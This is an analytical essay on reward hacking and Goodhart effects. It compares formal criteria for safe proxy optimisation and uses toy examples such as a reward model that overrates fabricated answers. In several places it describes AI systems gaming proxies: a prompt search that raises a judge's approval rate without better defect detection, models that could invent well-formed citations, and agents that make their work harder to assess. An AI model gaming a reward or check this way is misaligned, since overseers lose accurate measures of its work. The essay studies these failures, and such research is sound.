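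Almost nothing follows from a proxy failing the criterion. The noise-only proxy fails, yet maximising it produces the best possible policy. The four-answer proxy also fails, and maximising it is disastrous, but hacking still depends on whether training finds D. A procedure that draws only 50 answers from the base policy has a 61% chance of never drawing D. Wahi distinguishes more generally between the policies that a method can represent and those that a particular optimiser finds within its budget.

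### Choosing among tested policies

An imperfect proxy can still be safe for choosing the best policy from a finite list. In the noise-only case, no error exceeds 0.3 and the true returns of the three fixed policies are 1 apart, so the errors can't reverse the order of any two. To check this, the developer needs to know a limit on the errors for the listed policies and the smallest gap between their true returns. If the errors are too small to reverse the order, the developer may take the policy with the highest proxy return.

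The same assurance does not cover training the policy further or blending it with another policy on the list. Blending A with C was enough to create a reversal with B.

It also matters where the testing took place. Almost any finite list has some imperfect proxy that is safe in this way, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to errors in a simulator. There are finite lists for which every simulator either ranks the policies just as reality does, ranks them all equal, or gets some pair the wrong way round. (The one-step example hides this problem. Nothing follows the answer, so a wrong model of what happens next can't affect any return.)

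Wahi warns about what counts as "tested". New questions scored by the same judge can reveal that a system has memorised the old ones, but not that the judge has a weakness. Rescoring the old questions with a different judge can expose that weakness but would miss memorisation. Ruling out both problems requires new questions and an independent judge.

### Stopping at a given slope

A developer with a valid upper bound on the projected angle may keep training as long as the proxy return rises steeply enough per unit of occupancy moved. This rule works well in the noise-only case. Starting from equal shares, steepest ascent first removes A, leaving a policy of 26% B and 74% C with a true return of 1.74. It then replaces B with C, and the proxy return rises at 63% of the steepest possible slope. Any bound up to 39° permits this second stage, and the actual angle is only 9°. A developer who can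 only guarantee a bound of 45° has to stop at a true return of 1.74.

In the four-answer case, a correct bound is at least 123°, so the developer may not take any step. When the bound is above 90°, the possible true rewards always include one whose return the step would lower. Taking no step is a good choice for steepest ascent, because its first step raises the probability of D nine times as fast as that of C, no matter how rarely the base policy gives D, and the true return falls immediately.

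Some optimisation of this proxy still raises the true return. If the system draws two answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the higher score, C rises from 33% to 54% of answers, D rises only from 1% to 2%, and the true return rises from 0.97 to 1.38. The stop signal therefore means that further optimisation is no longer guaranteed to raise the true return, which can happen well before the true return peaks.

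If the developer computes the angle from A, B and C alone, the result is zero, and the rule allows training to continue to D.

### Deploying if a bound is positive

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem lets the developer test a finished policy. The developer needs the correlation r under the base policy, the proxy gain, the chi-squared divergence, and confidence that the policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. If the resulting bound is positive, the policy beats the base policy on the true reward, and the developer may deploy it instead.

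A developer could also search for the policy with the best bound. For the four answers, that policy gives C 85% of the time and B and D about 7% each. Its guaranteed gain is higher than that of "always C" (0.39 versus 0.23), but its actual gain is lower (0.66 versus 1.03). A policy with a higher guarantee can therefore be worse, and this one also fabricates seven times as often as the base policy.

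A policy can have a negative bound and still be better than the base policy. "Always B", for example, has a bound of −1.09, but its true return is slightly higher than the base policy's.

There is also a limit to how much the test can promise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound, in standard deviations of the true reward, never exceeds

√χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r.

At r = 0.76, √χ² is multiplied by 0.46, so a guaranteed gain of a full standard deviation requires a χ² divergence of at least about 4.7. A developer who stays very close to the base policy is safe, but can't prove much of an improvement.

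The result depends heavily on measuring r and χ² as well as proxy gain. Wahi derives a bound that requires only the KL divergence and the range of the reward model's errors, M. The gap between proxy return and true return can change by at most M × √(KL/2). For the four answers, M is 6, and "always C" has a KL divergence of 1.11, so the gap could grow by as much as 4.5. Subtracting that from the proxy gain of 0.97 guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 3.5. Wahi acknowledges that the bound can be loose, and here it gives no reason to deploy "always C", even though that policy more than doubles the true return.

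Staying above the base policy also doesn't show that the proxy gain was real. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search revised the prompt of a model that identifies defects. One revision raised the rate at which a judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, just by using words the judge tended to approve. The precision of the defects it identified didn't change. If precision is the true reward, the revised system hasn't fallen below its predecessor, so this isn't hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, but a developer would still be wrong to read the 80% approval rate as progress.

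### Selecting harder

The selection models permit a developer to keep raising the threshold or drawing more samples if the error has a thin tail and doesn't depend on the goal. To check these conditions, the developer has to know the error's distribution, including its rare values.

The reward model's error on the four answers is 0 for A, B and C and 6 for D. It never exceeds 6, so it has no heavy tail, but it depends entirely on the quality of the answer. Best-of-n sampling gives D unless all n samples avoid it, and a little algebra gives a true return of

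4 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.66ⁿ − 0.33ⁿ − 2.

| Samples (n) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.97 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 0.96 | −0.54 |

Six samples is the best choice, and selecting from 30 is worse than not selecting at all. Under training with a KL penalty, the true return also rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. It peaks at 1.21 at a penalty strength of about 1.5, drops below the base policy's return at a strength of 0.85, and then approaches −2. The peak is lower than for best-of-n because the penalised policy multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to its score divided by the penalty strength, which helps D, with its score of 4, far more than C.

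If the developer had measured every n, the first six columns of such a table would not have shown what happens at n = 30. An improvement under mild selection therefore doesn't justify stronger selection. The overall correlation doesn't show whether stronger selection would help either, because it is 0.76 however many samples the developer draws.

Independence is also not necessary. The noise-only reward model overestimates the worst answer the most, so its errors depend on quality. But it ranks all three answers correctly, and drawing more samples always helps.

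### Retraining until nothing changes

A developer who reaches a performatively stable model may stop retraining. To reach one, they need fresh data after each deployment, and other people must respond weakly enough for retraining to settle. The developer may then conclude only that no other model would do better on current data by the loss they chose.

In the four-answer example, nobody responds to the model. If the loss is the negative of the reward model's score, retraining immediately settles on "always D". That policy is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, even though it is the worst one available.

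### Leaving the measure within reach

D may score 4 because the reward model can't recognise a fabrication, or because D contains a command that overwrites the score. The four numbers in the proxy row are the same in both cases, so unhackability, the correlation and the angle give the same results.

Only a causal diagram distinguishes the two cases, because the chain from the model's decision through the stored score to the model's utility exists only if D overwrites the score. A developer who knows the causal structure and finds no such chain can conclude that the model has nothing to gain by interfering with the stored score, though the score could still be wrong.

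## Can a single criterion cover all four kinds?

The table below collects the verdicts so far. They cover only harmful cases, in which the true return falls, and assume that the developer's numbers are right and that the state records everything the agent can do. "Lets through" means that a criterion's model can represent the effect but the criterion doesn't exclude it. The adversarial effect has two columns because the verdicts differ for trained agents and for outsiders who respond to the measure.

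| Criterion | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial: trained agent | Adversarial: outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhackable over all policies | rules out | rules out | rules out | rules out | cannot express |
| Unhackable over a finite list | rules out on the list | rules out on the list | rules out on the list | rules out on the list | cannot express |
| Stopping rule with a valid angle | rules out | rules out | rules out | rules out | cannot express |
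| True return below the base policy's | counts | counts | counts | counts | cannot express |
| Positive correlation bound | rules out | rules out | rules out | rules out | cannot express |
| Thin-tailed error, independent of the goal | rules out | rules out | cannot express | cannot express | cannot express |
| No incentive to control the measure | lets through | lets through | rules out tampering | rules out tampering | lets through |
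| Performatively optimal | cannot express | cannot express | cannot express | cannot express | rules out if the loss is the true one |

Only performative optimality deals with outsiders, and its single loss leaves no room for a difference between proxy and true reward.

### Checking every policy

One could try to extend unhackability to cover outsiders' responses. The criterion would compare combinations of a policy and the environment that results once people have responded. A proxy would pass if no two combinations form a reversed pair. This is at least as strict as the original criterion, because it still includes every pair of policies within one environment. Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that any informative proxy that passes is equivalent to the true reward.

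Optimizing even the true reward can lead to a loss when the environment responds to the policy. In Mandal and colleagues' two-action example, the best policy chooses action a 25% of the time and earns 0.525 on average. Under that policy, action b pays 0.55 and action a pays 0.45, so a developer who retrains on this data switches entirely to action b. The environment then adjusts so that both actions pay 0.5, and the average reward falls to 0.5. There is no reversed pair, because the proxy and true reward are identical. The developer's mistake was expecting action b to keep paying 0.55, which no comparison between two rewards can detect.

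### Checking the result

An outcome criterion avoids this difficulty. It requires that the true return after optimisation, once the world has responded, be no lower than before. It covers harmful cases of all four effects, including tampering that the state doesn't record and neglect that an agent hides from inspectors, because it applies however the loss came about. However, the developer can apply it only after optimisation, and only by measuring the true return, so it can't establish in advance that optimisation is safe.

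*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes two diagnostics of this kind for use during training. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent window, which should stay near 1. The other is a "regret gap",

proxy gain − α × true gain,

where α is the slope of the proxy against the true reward over the first tenth of training. Neither matches the outcome criterion exactly. If α is 1, the proxy has gained 10 and the true reward 4, the gap is 6 although the true reward has improved. If instead the true reward falls by one unit for every unit the proxy gains, right from the start, then α is −1. After a proxy gain of 10 and a true loss of 10, the gap is 10 − (−1)(−10) = 0, as if all were well. (The paper assumes that the two rewards move together during the first tenth, which excludes this case, and the correlation would reveal it.)

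Replacing the true reward with a measure that is easier to compute brings back the original problem. The same paper checks whether legal citations have plausible volume, year and page numbers, but warns that passing this check doesn't show that the cases exist. A model optimised against this check could learn to invent well-formed citations.

### Which results count as failure?

An outcome criterion needs a threshold, and the true return before optimisation is only one option. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise several others. Falling short of the best possible result may be only a missed opportunity. The worst possible result is what a malicious agent would aim for, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does damage while pursuing the wrong goal. Marklund and colleagues also object to the base policy that Laidlaw and colleagues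 use. The base policy may be good, so a worse policy can still be beneficial, and a single threshold can't separate a slight loss from a severe one.

They propose two reference values instead. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it comes from the distribution over events that has the shortest computer program and is independent of the true reward. An expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

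V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

Their main illustration is a city that somebody has built in the computer game Minecraft. If each of a billion blocks were random, the city would be gone, but the result would also be very unlikely to contain anything the builder detests. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst case. (Their argument that every simple distribution gives a similar result is informal, and the simplest distribution depends on the programming language.)

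It can matter a great deal whether an outcome is compared with the world before the agent acted or with what would have happened without the agent. In the gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state people have left the world in, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world in its present state would score 4.1. Nothing would be worse than before, but the value would have fallen 47% of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

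In the example with four kinds of answer, selecting the best of 30 gives a true return of 0.96, just below the base policy's 0.97, so it counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The system is still useful by the baseline value, though, because giving no answer returns 0. Selecting the best of 100 returns −0.54, which is hacking under the same definition and also worse than giving no answer. The catastrophic scale doesn't apply here because random text is worth no more than no answer, so there is no gap between the two reference values.

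The threshold also determines which Goodhart effects count as failures. Strong selection on independent, heavy-tailed noise brings the goal's average value back to where it started. That is a failure if the threshold is the highest true return reached along the way, as in Karwowski and colleagues' measure of a drop, but not if it is the base policy's return. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to cover all four effects, but only because fewer losses count as failures.

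### Coverage, non-triviality and checkability

The remaining criteria each need a particular quantity rather than full knowledge of the true reward, but some Goodhart effect can make each quantity unreliable. An estimate of the angle can miss the one overrated activity that training will find. The correlation is easier to estimate, but an agent that behaves differently when observed can distort the divergence used with it. A measured tail describes the errors only until an intervention changes them. A causal diagram may omit the path through which the agent affects the measure. A model of how people respond depends on how hard it is for them to change their behavior, which they have little reason to reveal.

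This suggests a general conflict, although no published source seems to state it in this form. Ideally, a criterion would have three properties:

- Coverage: if a proxy passes, optimising it can't push the true return below the threshold through any of the four effects.
- Non-triviality: at least one informative proxy passes without being equivalent to the true reward.
- Checkability: the developer can tell whether a proxy passes before optimising it, using observations of ordinary behaviour.

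Suppose a proxy passes a checkable criterion, but optimising it strongly would lead to behaviour that nobody has observed. That behaviour could be disastrous in a second world where all the observations are the same. The proxy would still pass there, because the criterion depends only on the observations. The criterion therefore can't rule out every harmful proxy, so it doesn't cover all four kinds.

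The criterion could avoid this only by rejecting every proxy whose optimisation leads beyond the observations. That would exclude even the true reward of the first world, because it is a bad proxy in the second. Everitt and colleagues used a similar pair of indistinguishable worlds to show that no agent can guarantee low regret when its reward could be corrupted in any way.

Requiring unhackability over all policies sacrifices non-triviality and most of checkability, and still doesn't cover the outsiders. The outcome criterion has coverage and is non-trivial, but the developer can't check it in advance. The angle, correlation and tail criteria accept some proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward, but each loses coverage when the quantity it relies on is wrong.

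### Weak optimisation is an exception

The argument assumes that optimisation leads to unobserved behaviour, but weak optimisation rarely does. Suppose the developer in the four-answer example has drawn 300 answers from the base policy and seen only A, B and C, about equally often. The developer can then be 95% confident that all other answers together make up at most 1% of the policy's output. Suppose the developer also knows that the proxy reward is never above 4 and the true reward is never below −2.

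Training with a KL penalty of strength 4 raises the share of C from 33% to 41%, while the share of an unseen answer with the maximum score rises only from 1% to about 2%. Even if that answer is as bad as possible, the true return rises from 0.97 to 1.10. The developer could calculate this without having seen D.

This counterexample shows that the conflict isn't general. The proxy isn't equivalent to the true reward, the evidence comes from ordinary behaviour, and the guarantee covers fixed noise, extremal errors and any causal effect that works through the answers' scores. But the guaranteed gain is modest. The guarantee also fails if an answer can overwrite its own score with 400, and it doesn't cover outsiders, who may respond strongly to a measure even if the developer barely optimises it. The conflict remains for strong optimisation, and for any optimisation where others can access or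 respond to the measure.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove results about both strong and weak optimisation. Their first theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. If its expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(V†, q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome on purpose, q is slightly above what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward, and KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q.

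For V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A developer could supply that much. The paper argues that the real requirement is prohibitive, because a single good outcome might take terabytes to specify and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of alternatives. The strength of the obstacle therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are. The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by allowing perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes, but not between them.

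Goldilocks' Law is a theorem about weak optimisation. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better average result than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that policies that look equally good without information sometimes differ in quality. The theorem doesn't specify which strength to use. It also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, so it doesn't cover publishers who respond to the proxy.

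### Can several criteria share the work?

A developer could require a proxy to meet several criteria, and some of them complement each other. For example, the correlation bound assumes that the proxy depends only on the recorded state and action. If the agent has no path to the measure, it can't break that assumption by tampering.

One can also allow for outsiders by subtracting the most their response could cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the response changes the probabilities of the next states by at most δ. One can then simulate the old and new worlds side by side so that they stay together at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. Once they separate, the worst case is a loss of 1 at every later step. A policy's return therefore changes by at most

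1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* follows from the same bound. With γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10, and a response of 1% lowers the return by at most 0.83. If the correlation bound guarantees a gain of 1 before anyone responds, the policy still has a net gain afterwards. A response of 2% could lower the return by 1.53, more than the guaranteed gain.

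So the assumptions can all hold together, but only if the response is weak and doesn't change the reward for any state and action. The developer also has to know δ in advance, although outsiders determine it.

The combination can also fail when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose a school authority improves its teaching policy every year, each time with a guaranteed gain of 0.3 over last year's policy in the current environment. If the response then lowers the true return by 0.5 every year, the net loss is 0.2 a year, or 1 over five years, even though the policy passed every annual check. To notice the loss, the authority would have to measure the true return and compare it with the first year's.

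### One reward table, several causes

Marks of 3 for explaining, 2 for problems and 4 for films can arise in different ways. The Goodhart effect is extremal if no teacher was showing films when the authority validated the test, so nobody noticed that films earn too many marks. It is causal if the authority sent every school films of the worked solutions, so that correct steps no longer indicate understanding. It is adversarial if a publisher made the films after learning the format of the test. The criteria that compare the two rewards give the same result in all three cases if the base policy and environment are the same.

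The remedies differ. In the extremal case, the authority can assess the films once and correct their mark. In the causal case, it could withdraw the films or set questions whose solutions they don't contain. In the adversarial case, correcting the mark may achieve little because the publisher can release a workbook worth 4 marks the following year, so the authority has to anticipate the publisher's response when it chooses a test.

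*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between flawed rewards, which designers generally need to change, and loopholes in the environment, which they usually need to close by fixing bugs or enforcing constraints. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together specify the task. For instance, the authority could either stop giving marks for films or ban them.

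A remedy for one cause can also work less well against another. Wang and Huang point out that extending an evaluation helps against an agent that merely neglects what nobody checks, but it may help less if the agent also makes its work harder to assess.

Most definitions of reward hacking classify outcomes or reward functions, not mechanisms, so they can show that something has gone wrong without showing what to repair. Pan and colleagues' classification of faulty proxies matches what these definitions can detect more closely than the four Goodhart effects do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* cites it as dividing these proxies into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, which are faults in the proxy's content, regardless of who or what caused them.

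### Are there really four kinds?

Manheim and Garrabrant claim only that there are at least four mechanisms, so a criterion that covered all four might still miss a fifth. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes a possible fifth. An agent was learning to cross a room, and leaving the permitted area ended the attempt without a penalty. Clumsy attempts lost it points and success was too hard to find, so it learned to leave at once. Crossing the room still earned the highest reward, but giving up earned more than trying badly. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. The unhackability definition still covers this case, as long as a clumsy attempt is truly better than none. Definitions based on rankings or outcomes don't need a complete list of mechanisms.

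The same post argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law. If taller basketball players are better on average, height remains as good a guide among very tall players as it was before, and choosing by height merely gives an imperfect result. This is a fair description of selection with independent normal noise, although the post concedes that the correlation weakens among the selected items. It doesn't fit heavy-tailed noise, where stricter selection eventually makes the result worse. Removing the regressional effect from the list would also do little to resolve the conflict over coverage, which comes mainly from unobserved behaviour, interference and other agents. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional effect seems the easiest of the four to beat.

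The categories also overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effects often occur together, and Gao and colleagues treat the causal effect as a generalisation of the regressional one. This overlap would be a serious fault if every failure had to fit exactly one class, but it matters less for choosing remedies. If a reward model overrates long answers partly through random error and partly because length no longer reflects information, the developer can address both causes.

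Another complaint is that the taxonomy defines three effects by statistics or causal structure and the fourth by the presence of another agent. The post's author came to accept this as perhaps the best anyone can do. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure mode, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who sets off a mechanism and isn't a fourth mechanism. That would explain why the adversarial effect needed two columns in the table, since a model with a fixed environment includes the trained agent's choices but not the publisher's.
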